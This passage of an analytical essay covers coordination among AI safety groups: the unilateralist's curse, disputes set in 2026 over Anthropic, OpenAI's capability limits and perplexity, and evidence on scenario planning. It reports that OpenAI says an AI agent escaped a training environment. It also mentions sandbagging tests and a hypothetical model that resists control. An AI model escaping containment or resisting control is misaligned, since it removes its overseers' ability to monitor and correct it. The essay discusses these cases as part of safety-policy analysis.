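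*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when any one of several groups can act alone. Even if they all want what is best and make honest errors in both directions, the most optimistic group decides for everyone. In 1859, for example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin released some because he thought a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

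The curse also works in reverse. If a treaty needs ten signatures and each government independently has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty has about a 40% chance of failing. Requiring everyone's consent therefore reduces the risk of acting wrongly but raises the risk of blocking a good action.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the groups start by sharing their evidence, though this may be impossible if the evidence is dangerous to share. Each group can also require a higher expected benefit before it acts. In their example, a single group should act if its estimate of the benefit is above zero. With four groups, each should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation (the typical size of an error) above zero.

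The groups can also let someone else decide. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the extra risk that comes from having many groups, although it wouldn't correct that person's own errors. A vote or a trusted institution would be more sensible. People who think the decision is wrong can still say so. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, summed this up as "comply in action, defy in thought".

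The 40% depends on the groups deciding independently. If all ten ask the same adviser and always agree, the chance of a harmful step falls to 5%. Shared opinions, which can make research worse, are an advantage here. But if the adviser is wrong, no group will object.

A LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who defied the majority, such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, have often done a lot of good. The 2016 paper concedes that its principle might not have improved history on the whole, because societies already discourage dissent in many other ways.

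This is a good reason not to apply the principle to everything, and Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, offers a way to decide when to use it. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are there to catch any danger. The curse matters most where there are no such safeguards. Armstrong thinks they are likely to be missing for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and that future AI falls into all three categories.

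### Sorting AI safety work

Nobody has measured how much different kinds of AI safety work depend on acting alike, so the table is a matter of judgment.

| Kind of work | What suits it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Formats for incident reports; technical standards for monitoring chips | A fixed plan | Incompatible versions are nearly useless, and the right version changes slowly |
| Responding to a stolen or escaped model; deciding how much testing new models need | A shared picture that people keep updating | Conditions change quickly for everyone, and one group's response affects the others |
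| Patching software; advising local legislators; teaching | Local adaptation | Local needs vary, and one group rarely spoils another's work |
| Looking for new alignment methods | A divided search with shared results | One success can help everyone, and nobody knows which method will work |
| Publishing instructions for a biological weapon; releasing a dangerous model for anyone to download | A limit that everyone observes | One group can cause harm that nobody can reverse |

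Many projects belong in more than one row. Several teams should try different ways to build a sandbagging test. Once one of the tests works, developers need to run it the same way, or outsiders can't compare the results. The limit on publishing details that would help a developer cheat belongs in the last row, because one team could ruin the test for everyone by publishing them. Even software patches sometimes need a common release date, since the first company to announce a flaw also tells attackers where to look in everyone else's systems.

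People will also disagree about which row applies. Someone who thinks society can adapt to a newly released model will compare it to the malaria drug, where there are plenty of chances to catch a problem later. Someone who thinks the model could help kill millions will compare it to the rabbits. They might agree about the unilateralist's curse and still disagree about whether to release the model.

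## Do people in AI safety agree on a goal to share?

Two people who disagree about releasing a model can share an intent only if they want the same outcome. Most people in AI safety say they want roughly the same one, in which humanity survives and people keep control of advanced AI. But they disagree about whether anyone can stop companies and countries from racing to build superintelligence. That leaves them divided over what everyone should do in the meantime, and unlike an army, they have no commander to settle the argument.

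### Stop the race, or make it go well

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, describes a growing split. Some people think superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so they want their own company or country to build it first and do it safely. Others think racing would end in extinction, tyranny or a loss of control, so nobody should race. Tegmark says the first group tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while the second tends to want binding standards like those for medicines, which companies can't sell until independent experts approve them.

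Tegmark thinks two public statements show the split. In 2023 people on both sides signed a short statement about the risk of extinction, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In 2025 he invited the chief executives of all the American frontier developers to sign a call to prohibit superintelligence, and none did. He admits that a person's employer doesn't fully predict their opinion. Someone at a leading company told him that only fear for his career kept him from signing, so Tegmark offered to collect signatures that would count only if, say, five or ten colleagues signed too.

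But someone can refuse to sign without wanting to race. One commenter, apparently an OpenAI employee, thought a prohibition would drive development into secrecy. Another wanted global coordination, plus safety research in case that failed, but didn't think a relatively responsible developer should stop alone, a position that doesn't fit neatly on either side. Several readers worried that asking people to pick a side would deepen the division. Someone replied that people were already trying to do very different things, and that a false appearance of unity hid this.

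*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, treats the split as a division of labor. One group seeks an international agreement to stop the race, so that humanity can build aligned superintelligence later. The other tries to make the transition to superintelligence go well even if the race continues. The writer, who is pessimistic about alignment, thinks each group can be glad the other exists. The writer also believes far more money goes to surviving the race than to stopping it, but gives no figures. If so, even someone who doubts that the race will stop might do more good by helping to stop it, because so few people are trying.

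This is right about a lot of ordinary work. A campaign for a treaty and an experiment on monitoring AI don't interfere with each other, and the experiment will be useful if the treaty fails. Problems arise when an action that helps one effort sets back another.

Working for a leading company is the most common example. A safety researcher who joins Anthropic, where much of the field's talent already works, may make its models safer. The researcher also adds to the company's skill and reputation, which helps it compete. Someone trying to stop the race could reasonably think the world would be better off if the researcher stayed away.

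There is a similar conflict over speed. A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* points out that someone who isn't trying to stop the race, and who trusts one developer more than the rest, will want that developer to go faster. Another commenter describes a strategy of building powerful AI first, using frightening demonstrations to win over world leaders, and then using the lead to work on safety. People who want to pause now are trying to prevent that AI from being built.

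### What people would have to settle

The same discussion lists questions on which people who know the arguments still disagree. Can people keep an AI correctable as it becomes more capable? Could AI suddenly become so much more capable that the next training run would be the last? Could a demonstration by fairly weak AI be alarming enough to change politics? Would a long pause become unstable, or produce a bureaucracy that made sensible decisions harder?

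These are factual questions, most of which nobody can answer yet. Someone who changed their mind about them might well change sides while still wanting the same things.

The list also includes a different kind of view, which is that an AI that replaced humanity might have moral value of its own and be an interesting successor. Anyone content with that outcome doesn't share the goal of keeping people in control, and better evidence about alignment wouldn't bring them closer to it. The commenter doesn't estimate how many people hold this view.

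Other commenters suspect that some people really want money, status or the feeling of being in control, and that their arguments for working at AI companies are rationalizations. The person who compiled the list had talked to several such people and found them mostly sincere. These people had gone through the case for pessimism step by step and didn't believe some of the steps. But people who agreed to that conversation may be more sincere than those who didn't, so these conversations can't rule out the suspicion.

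### RAND's common ground

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a paper from the American research organization RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) propose a goal meant to be useful to people on both sides of such arguments. They think humanity needs two things to benefit from AI: a way of living alongside AI that leaves people meaningful agency (roughly, real influence over their own future), and a "global security architecture" that keeps rival powers stable enough to make this possible.

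According to Yuan (2026), who introduced a Chinese version of the paper at Fudan University, the quarrel between those who insist on rapid progress and those who see AI as a threat to humanity's existence obscures the question of what people must not give up. RAND's answer is the ability to steer, which people can protect by keeping their agency and leaving themselves options. The paper recommends designing concrete strategies and institutions to protect that ability instead of arguing in general terms. Yuan says the paper finds that even Washington and Beijing want to avoid a future in which they can no longer decide their own course.

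Keeping options open is a good goal for people who disagree about the facts, because they don't have to agree first on how hard alignment is. People who want to stop the race can accept it, since losing control of a superintelligence would remove every other option. People who want to continue carefully can accept it too, as long as any pause is temporary.

But RAND's goal is vague about whose agency counts. A government could protect its own self-determination while using AI to take away its citizens', which is close to Séb Krier's worry about Plan A. Governments can also disagree about stability. Washington may believe that an American lead keeps the world stable, while Beijing believes it makes the world less stable. The goal would need limits before it could guide many decisions.

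### Three exchanges in late 2026

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). The signers accuse Anthropic of warning about recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better versions of itself) while racing to build it first. They also accuse it of quietly weakening its safety pledges and using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. They conclude, "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signers within a week.

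The center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), rightly describes the signers as a rare coalition. They include Tegmark, Nate Soares of MIRI and the founder of the campaign group PauseAI. The head of the Authors Guild and a former prime minister of Nepal also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) identifies Verdon with "e/acc", a movement that wants AI to advance faster. The signers agree about one company, but Soares and Verdon want nearly opposite things from AI, so their signatures can't be evidence of a shared goal.

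Anthropic's stated goals are arguably closer to Soares's than Verdon's are. In its share prospectus, the company warned investors that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. It told Nolan that it wants a "race to the top", in which it shows that careful development can succeed commercially and makes other companies compete on safety. Its critics think it has added another fast competitor to the ordinary race. The two sides disagree mainly about cause and effect, and nobody can observe what the other companies would have done without Anthropic.

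The word "safe" adds to the confusion. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that in July Tegmark's own institute ranked Anthropic first of nine companies for safety but gave it only a C+. A company can be the safest of nine and still be unsafe, so Tegmark wasn't contradicting himself when he signed. The charge about weakened pledges is fair, although "quietly" is a poor description of the February changes, which Anthropic published and explained. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a retreat across the industry.

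On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

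As written, this resembles the rule for medicines that Tegmark likes, since the developer has to show that its product is safe before going further. But a drug company doesn't decide whether its own evidence is good enough. Altman and Brockman don't say who would check the developers, what would happen to one that broke the rules, or where the first limit should be. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes a little too far, because a condition can restrain a company even before anyone sets a number. But the condition can't do much if the company alone decides whether it has been met.

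People in AI safety may also have some disagreement about the goal itself. Altman and Brockman consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Proposing a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people means assuming that somebody will build it. Some people who want to stop the race would accept superintelligence once it is safe, while others may not want it at all.

The third exchange was about how to measure capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed comparing developers' models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right piece a probability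 of 1/8 would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8. Raising that probability to 1/4 would lower the loss to about 1.39 and the perplexity to 4.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agrees that developers need shared measures, publishes Anthropic's own loss figures and offers to collaborate. But loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later reinforcement learning that teaches it skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks that a limit based on it would have drawbacks that developers would need to reduce. A common objection is that models could stay under the limit and still become more capable through reinforcement learning.

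In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models anyone can download, scores on a general index of capability rose about 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as they did for the best models overall. If that held under a limit, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months (between 16 and 34, given the uncertainty in the estimate). Progress could be faster than that, since companies would move people and money into whatever the limit didn't cover. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

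Kaplan and Pachocki are rivals who disagree about a tool, and they can make progress by publishing data. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a roundup of reactions, includes one from someone at the evaluator METR who also doubted that perplexity was exactly right but preferred it to counting computing power, because companies keep getting more out of the same chips. All of these people can work on improving the measure without settling what the future should look like.

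| Exchange | Ends | Facts | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement against Anthropic | The signers disagree among themselves; the safety campaigners and Anthropic both say they want human control | Does Anthropic make the race safer, or only faster? | Should a careful company compete at all? |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Most people can accept human control; not everyone wants superintelligence | Can people still monitor the best models? | Who checks, where is the first limit, and what is the penalty? |
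| Kaplan's reply on measurement | Little visible disagreement | How much progress would a limit on loss miss? | Which other measures should developers add? |

Agreement gets harder as the decision requires more sacrifice. Nearly everyone can endorse human control, and rivals can share a graph, but they haven't agreed on who has to stop or when.

### Mission command without a commander

Even a goal everyone accepted wouldn't be enough for mission command. Armies also rely on authority, common training, resources, trust and shared definitions.

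The most obvious gap is that no one in AI safety has the authority of a commander, who can choose between rival goals, reassign a unit and replace an officer who ignores the intent. According to Constantin, OpenAI says that an AI agent got out of a closed training environment, and that the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September. OpenAI couldn't order anyone else to pause, so it bore what it calls a real competitive cost.

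People in AI safety share only some of their training. They have often taken the same courses and read the same essays, but they come from different traditions. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen distinguishes the network that grew up around LessWrong from the one around the funder Coefficient Giving, and warns of "vast disagreement" within AI safety. In the discussion of *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, people couldn't agree on what counts as a good critique or a good record of being right. Coast Guard crews from different states could fly together because they had practiced the same procedures, but reading the same essays doesn't prepare people to work together in that way.

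A military superior who assigns a goal is also supposed to provide the means, but in AI safety the people with a goal often have to persuade someone else to pay for it. Someone who shared *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on the Effective Altruism Forum concluded that the vast majority of money, power and influence in effective altruism was on the side of the race. This is one unhappy participant's impression, but *Plan 1 and Plan 2* takes the same view. If they are right, a shared intent could describe both efforts as essential even though only one had the staff to do its part.

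Trust seems to be declining. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September because he thought the two companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. An army that wants initiative has to back people who make good-faith mistakes, but the employee who was afraid to sign Tegmark's statement didn't trust his own company to tolerate him stating an opinion.

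People also use the same terms differently. Some of Shattuck's officers disagreed about what it meant to "delay" an enemy. In AI safety, people disagree about "superintelligence", "safe" and "pacing", which are in the titles of their proposals. Altman has described three industry proposals to OpenAI's staff, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon find out how hard it is to get developers to agree on how to pace AI. Tegmark deliberately left his terms loose, arguing that experts can write precise definitions once there is political will for a ban. Legislators can wait for those definitions when they write a law, but a researcher who has to decide this month whether a project violates a shared intent needs them sooner.

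### Who could act as commander?

Companies come closest to having a shared goal. A chief executive can set one, give a team computing power, let it choose its methods and stop the project if it goes badly. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, far more than any safety nonprofit, and this approach, called mission command, could work quite well inside such a company. But its leaders also answer to shareholders, and people who think the company shouldn't be in the AI race won't adopt its goal.

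Large funders have a looser kind of command. They can decide which of two efforts gets staff, and a nonprofit that depends on one funder will probably notice what that funder likes. But funders can't order a grantee to change course during a crisis, and they usually know less about the work than the people doing it. A funder that pays mostly for research at or near the leading companies has in effect chosen between the two efforts, even if it has never published a position on the race.

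Richard Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) explains why deliberately trying to build the missing authority might backfire. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, argues that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, tries to shape the values of AI systems, and favors people who share its worries when giving out jobs and grants. Outsiders can't easily tell this from ordinary ambition, so they resist. Ngo's examples of this resistance are public criticism of billionaire philanthropy and the rise of the accelerationist movement.

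Ngo particularly distrusts the idea that anyone's job is to "ensure" a good outcome, because people who think this way have to worry that others will spoil the plan. They try to control those people, which provokes resistance and leads them to seek more control. Ngo would rather people contribute in ways that the public regards as legitimate and that help if the rest of the world cooperates. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of trying to "amass power in the name of the greater good", which is much the reaction Ngo had predicted, although many of its signers came from AI safety.

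A later commenter on Ngo's post argues that AI safety would have become politically divisive in the United States anyway once voters cared about it, because of how elections work there. That may be true, and some resistance is worth provoking. A movement that asks governments to restrain the world's richest companies can't avoid seeking influence. Ngo's warning applies most directly to a central leadership that nobody outside the field chose, and to plans that work only if everyone obeys.

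Mission command therefore suits single organizations much better than it suits the whole field. The field can still borrow a brief statement of purpose and limits, the habit of asking others to explain the statement back, and the expectation that people will tell each other when they depart from it. All of this depends on people signing the statement voluntarily.

### A statement both sides could sign

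The following draft is an illustration, and nobody has adopted it. It uses only a few of Klein's components of intent, because a longer statement would give people more to disagree about.

- **Purpose:** People should stay able to decide how capable AI becomes, and to reverse a decision that turns out badly.
- **End state:** Every frontier developer can show outsiders that people are able to monitor, correct and shut down its AI systems. Nobody builds a system for which they can't show this.
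- **Limits:** Nobody hides evidence that an AI system has escaped or resisted control. Nobody uses fear of a rival as a reason to oppose a slowdown that would bind the rival too and that outsiders could check. Nobody who wants a slowdown obstructs safety research that would help if the slowdown failed. Nobody claims authority over the other signers in the name of this statement.

The purpose combines RAND's idea of keeping options open with OpenAI's stated aim of human control. The end state allows for a very long ban if nobody can ever show that people could control superintelligence, and for development to continue if someone can. People who would welcome AI as humanity's successor couldn't honestly sign.

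The limit on opposing a slowdown would probably deter the most signatories. Someone who expects a pause to produce a terrible bureaucracy could still oppose it on those grounds, and a company whose real worry was losing its lead could make the same argument. The limit would at least make companies defend their objections without mentioning China.

The statement leaves a great deal open.

| Decision | Someone trying to stop the race might | Someone trying to make it go well might |
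|---|---|---|
| Whether to take a safety job at a leading company | Refuse, because it helps the company compete | Accept, because the best models are there |
| Where to set the first limit on capability | Well below superintelligence | At the point where monitoring begins to fail |
| How to spend the next $10 million | Campaign for a treaty and ways to verify it | Pay for research on controlling AI |
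| Whether one developer should stop alone | Say yes, because its system is dangerous whatever others do | Say no, because less careful developers would take the lead |

Shattuck tested his officers with surprises, and a surprise could also divide the signers of this statement. Suppose a developer finds it can no longer tell what its newest model is doing, and a rival is two months behind. The developer has to tell others what it has found if the model has escaped or resisted control. The end state seems to require it to stop. But its managers could reply that the end state applies to every developer, that the rival will build the same thing within two months, and that they can serve the purpose better by staying ahead. The signers who want to stop the race would call this a betrayal, and some of the others would agree with the managers. To prevent this split, the signers would have to agree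 beforehand on who stops first and what the rest must do in return.

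## Does scenario planning improve decisions under deep uncertainty?

People who sign a shared statement of purpose still have to decide who does what if, for example, a developer can no longer tell what its newest model is doing. Companies often prepare for surprises through scenario planning, in which managers work through several possible futures instead of relying on one forecast. Royal Dutch Shell made the method famous in the 1970s. Researchers have since found that it changes what people recommend, but the evidence that it improves results is much weaker.

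### How Shell did it

In 1965 Shell introduced Unified Planning Machinery, a system that planned the whole business six years ahead, from the oil well to the gas station. Longer-range studies found that demand for oil would soon use up the world's spare supply, which would give the producing countries power over the price. The system couldn't plan for this because it assumed steady growth, and Shell replaced it with scenario planning. Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario work from 1971 to 1981, describes the change in *Scenarios* (1985).

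Wack's first attempt, for Shell's French company, combined two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful, and whether France would open up its oil market. The four resulting scenarios were too obvious to help anyone make a decision. Wack thought many companies got no further. By 1973 Shell's planners had a method with roughly five steps.

1. **Write rough scenarios to learn from.** In 1971 the planners wrote four. One contained no surprises, and the others assumed much higher taxes in the producing countries, slow economic growth, or a shift to coal and nuclear power. Shell's executives couldn't see what to do with them.
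2. **Separate what is already settled from what is uncertain.** Wack's example is heavy rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about it can be fairly sure that the water will reach the cities downstream within days.
3. **Work out what each main actor wants.** Iran's reserves would start to shrink, so it would want higher prices instead of higher production. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but couldn't usefully spend all the money. No major exporter had both ample reserves and a pressing need to sell them.
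4. **Build new scenarios from this analysis.** In 1972 one family of scenarios had a disruption in oil supply, followed by different responses. A second family assumed that there would somehow be enough oil, and showed what that would require.
5. **Test current strategies against the scenarios.** Shell asked its larger operating companies to do this with two of the disruption scenarios and one of the optimistic ones.

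Shell designed the second family of scenarios to make optimists uncomfortable. One of them required three "miracles". Exploration would have to succeed in every oil region at once, though Shell's own staff gave each region only a 30% chance. The producing countries would have to use up their reserves to suit their customers. And there could be no wars or accidents, because nobody would have oil to spare. Turner and Kokotajlo's scenario scrutiny tests AI policies in a similar way.

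In 1973 Shell's planners added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years later than they expected. They used these to measure how much the company would regret preparing too early.

### What the scenarios changed, and what they got credit for

The 1972 presentations impressed Shell's managers, but over the following months "no more than a third" of its critical decision centers acted on them. This shocked Wack, who decided that planners had to change how managers pictured the world as well as write a good document. The remaining doubters came around in October 1973, when the oil embargo began.

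Shell's 1972 scenarios got the date of the disruption wrong, putting it in 1975, and in 1973 the planners were sure that prices would rise but not when or by how much. Earlier long-range studies had already found the danger. According to a history in the Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell brought in Wack to try to get senior executives' attention, around the time its first oil-price scenarios went to them.

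So the scenarios probably helped mainly by persuading some managers to take a known danger seriously, and by giving them a common language for discussing it. Managers in Finland and New Zealand both knew what "the rapids" meant, and could prepare for them in different ways. Wack thought that without some common view, decentralized decisions would lead to "management anarchy".

Shell's reputation grew beyond this. The magazine's introduction to Wack's article also credits Shell with selling its excess oil in 1981, before a glut, while its competitors were stockpiling. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the scenario archives in Oxford, describes how consultants and management writers turned the method into a legend. It argues that Shell also used the scenarios to influence people outside the company. Planners took early versions to British and American policymakers to warn them about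 the threat from OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, and they used later ones to promote a future in which big oil companies still had a virtuous role. Scenarios written partly to persuade can still contain good analysis, but readers should ask whose interests they serve.

Shell's success also can't show how often scenario planning works. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using it (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, 2014). That is about 380 companies, but management books keep returning to Shell, much as military manuals favor stories in which initiative worked, a pattern called survivorship bias. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008) compares a successful exercise with a published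 failure, but two cases can't show which outcome is more common. According to a profile of Wack in the magazine strategy+business, most companies find it hard to turn their scenarios into decisions.

### Do companies that look ahead earn more?

Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) found that companies using scenario planning grew faster and had higher profits and returns on capital. Phadnis and colleagues point out that this could be reverse causation, since strong companies may have more time and money for planning.

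In *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (2018), Rohrbeck and Kum tried to deal with this problem by measuring planning first and profits seven years later. They invited 467 large European companies to take part in a survey in late 2008, and 83 gave complete and consistent answers. A manager at each company rated its foresight practices, such as watching for new technologies and challenging basic assumptions. Rohrbeck and Kum then compared each company's practices with its needs, which depended on how complex and changeable its market was.

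Only 36% of the companies had about the right amount of foresight. In 2015 their average profitability was 16%, compared with 12% for all the companies, and their market value had grown by 75% on average, compared with 25%. The paper presents these differences as a 33% advantage in profitability and a 200% advantage in growth.

In 2008 the relationship had been the opposite, with the best performers less prepared than the worst. That is good evidence against the simplest kind of reverse causation, in which profitable companies spend more on looking ahead. But it also means many of the prepared companies had more room to improve. Some would probably have moved up anyway as their luck returned to normal, although that wouldn't explain why they ended up ahead.

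The study has other weaknesses. Rohrbeck and Kum found 2015 profits for only 70 of the 83 companies and market values for only 42. If some of the missing companies had collapsed, the averages leave out the worst results. Managers who rated their own company's practices may have rated them too generously. Rohrbeck and Kum also treated any difference above 15% as significant instead of calculating how likely it was to arise by chance. In one comparison, the prepared group had only about 20 companies, since a single company made up 5% of it.

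The researchers looked for causes by examining individual companies, but they chose companies that had followed the predicted pattern. A prepared company that failed, or an unprepared one that did well, would have been a better test.

None of the statements in the questionnaire mentions scenarios, which is the study's biggest limitation here. The study measures a general habit of looking ahead, which includes hiring people with wide knowledge and sharing information between departments. It gives some support to that habit but doesn't show how much scenarios add. Companies that practised more foresight than their market seemed to require lost 6% of their market value on average, although this group must have been very small.

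### What happens to people's judgment

Experiments can test scenario planning more directly. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) gave a decision task to 252 graduate management students. Those who used scenario planning were less prone to framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented as a loss instead of a gain. Their decisions were also rated better than those of students who used traditional planning tools, but according to Phadnis and colleagues, these ratings were self-reported, and people who have just spent time on an elaborate method may overrate their results.

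Phadnis and colleagues worked with experts on real decisions in three one-day workshops for American transport agencies, which had to choose investments such as highways, rail lines and ports for the next 30 years. The participants included business owners, executives and government planners. In two of the workshops, the researchers asked the participants which investments to make and how confident they were. They asked before the participants had read any scenario, again after a morning spent on one scenario, and a third time after the participants had heard about the others.

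In a scenario planning exercise at an ocean port, experts had changed 198 of their 285 judgments (69%) by the end of the day. Their average confidence barely moved, from 81.1% to 81.4%. This doesn't fit either of two earlier experiments with students, one of which found that scenarios lowered confidence and the other that they raised it.

The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether scenarios made people prefer flexible choices. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% before the exercise to 50% afterwards. Support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%.

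This may be the most useful result for a field that can't predict what is coming. But the study had no comparison group that spent the day discussing investments without scenarios, so the conversation alone might have had the same effect. The participants weren't responsible for the final decisions, and nobody knows whether the flexible choices turned out better. In AI safety, flexibility can also be a weakness. A treaty works only if countries commit themselves, and Anthropic's freedom to revise its scaling policy disappointed people who had relied on it.

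Two other experiments had different results. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, people played a business game in which they had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Players who had imagined several futures found it easier to switch, though the effect depended on how well they had been doing. *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility* found no significant change in how agile participants thought their organizations were. Both results can be true, since people may become more willing to change their own strategy without expecting their employer to change.

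### The pull of a detailed story

Scenarios can also make judgment worse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring experts' political forecasts, tested scenario exercises for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). After working through many possible futures, experts tended to assign too much probability to too many of them, so their probabilities added up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this.

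Suppose someone reads about five futures, only one of which can happen, and gives them chances of 40%, 35%, 30%, 30% and 25%, which add up to 160%. Dividing each by 1.6 brings the total to 100%, with chances of about 25%, 22%, 19%, 19% and 16%, but it doesn't remove the influence of whoever wrote the scenarios. If the writer had split the last future into two vivid versions, the reader would probably have given the pair more than 25% before the division.

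Tetlock's result and those of the transport workshops are compatible because they come from measuring different things. An expert can become more convinced that oil prices will triple without becoming more confident that a port needs a new rail line.

Part of the problem is that realistic details make a scenario more persuasive even though they make it less probable. A story in which China invades Taiwan, chip supplies collapse and AI progress slows can't be more likely than the invasion alone, but it can feel more likely because the consequences make the invasion easier to imagine.

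The researchers assigned each transport expert to a scenario partly at random, and the experts' views also moved toward the scenario they had read. When experts changed their minds about an investment that was useful in their scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favor, compared with 47% across all investments. When the investment was wasteful in their scenario, 69% of the changes were against it, compared with 53% overall. The result is slightly circular because the same people had voted on what was useful, but it should worry anyone whose picture of AI comes mainly from *AI 2027* or another single scenario. Experts who had been completely certain beforehand changed their minds only about half as often as the rest, so a scenario may have the least effect on the people who most need to reconsider.

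The person running the exercise also affects its results. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes lab and field studies by Crawford with managers, executives and postgraduate students. Participants who first saw real but one-sided material about the business environment built very different scenarios. An AI company and a campaign for a pause could each run an honest workshop with accurate reading material and still produce the futures they already believed in.

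Some precautions take little effort. Planners can ask people for probabilities before showing them any scenario, make sure the numbers add up, and have people who disagree choose the background reading together. No one seems to have tested whether these precautions are enough.

### What the oil companies did next

Shell's planners had concluded that one strategy would no longer suit every country, because the oil shock would affect each differently. Each national company would have to respond in its own way. Shell was already less centralized than its competitors, and it decentralized further.

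The price shocks of 1974 and 1979–80 forced the other big oil companies to rethink their strategies and reorganize too. Grant and Cibin (1996) found this in *Strategy, structure and market turbulence*, a study of eight of the ten largest from 1970 to 1991.

*Strategic planning in a turbulent environment* (Grant, 2003) examined how the oil majors planned after that. The companies still planned, although many people assumed that turbulence made planning almost impossible. But the purpose of planning had changed, and plans contained less about specific programs and more about goals. Headquarters set the general direction and performance targets, and managers in the business units made more of the decisions. Grant called this "planned emergence" because the strategy came largely from the units but within limits that headquarters had planned.

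This is probably the closest business comes to testing a detailed plan against a shared intent, and the companies ended up much nearer to shared intent. They had strong reasons to get it right and independently reached similar answers.

The companies all moved away from detailed central planning, but that doesn't prove they were right to do so. No similar company kept its detailed central plans through the same years, so there is nothing to compare them with. They may also have copied one another or wanted to cut the cost of their planning departments. All of them were large companies that had survived, so a study of them would miss any that decentralized and failed. Grant found that their planning helped them adapt but produced few new ideas.

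The oil companies' headquarters could also cut a unit's budget or replace its manager, and could tell fairly quickly from profits which units were doing badly. The units could mostly act separately, since a poor decision about gas stations in one country did little harm in another. Letting people choose their own means is much safer under those conditions. The same is true for AI safety groups that patch software, but not for developers racing one another.

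### Five futures for AI

In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, applied scenario planning to AI. Its paper *The future of AI* describes five scenarios that run into the late 2020s or early 2030s, each with two endings. It is meant to help policymakers find measures that work in very different futures.

The writers began with 25 factors that could affect important decisions and narrowed them to nine, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries or regions sign a binding safety agreement. They treated each factor as a yes-or-no question, which gave 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. They discarded the sets that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised these with help from 20 outside experts.

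The last two columns of the table are only illustrative judgments about how useful two kinds of safety work would be in each future.

| Scenario | What happens | Technology to verify a treaty | Defenses against AI hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI hits technical limits and settles into narrow uses | Little use | Useful, especially if hackers get good open models |
| Big AI | A few companies' AI agents transform work and give those companies great power | Some use, for monitoring the companies | Useful |
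| Diplomacy | A major AI incident slows development, and the slowdown either lasts or breaks down | Essential | Useful |
| Arms Race | The US and China back rival projects, leading to war or a long standoff | Might help to end the race | Essential |
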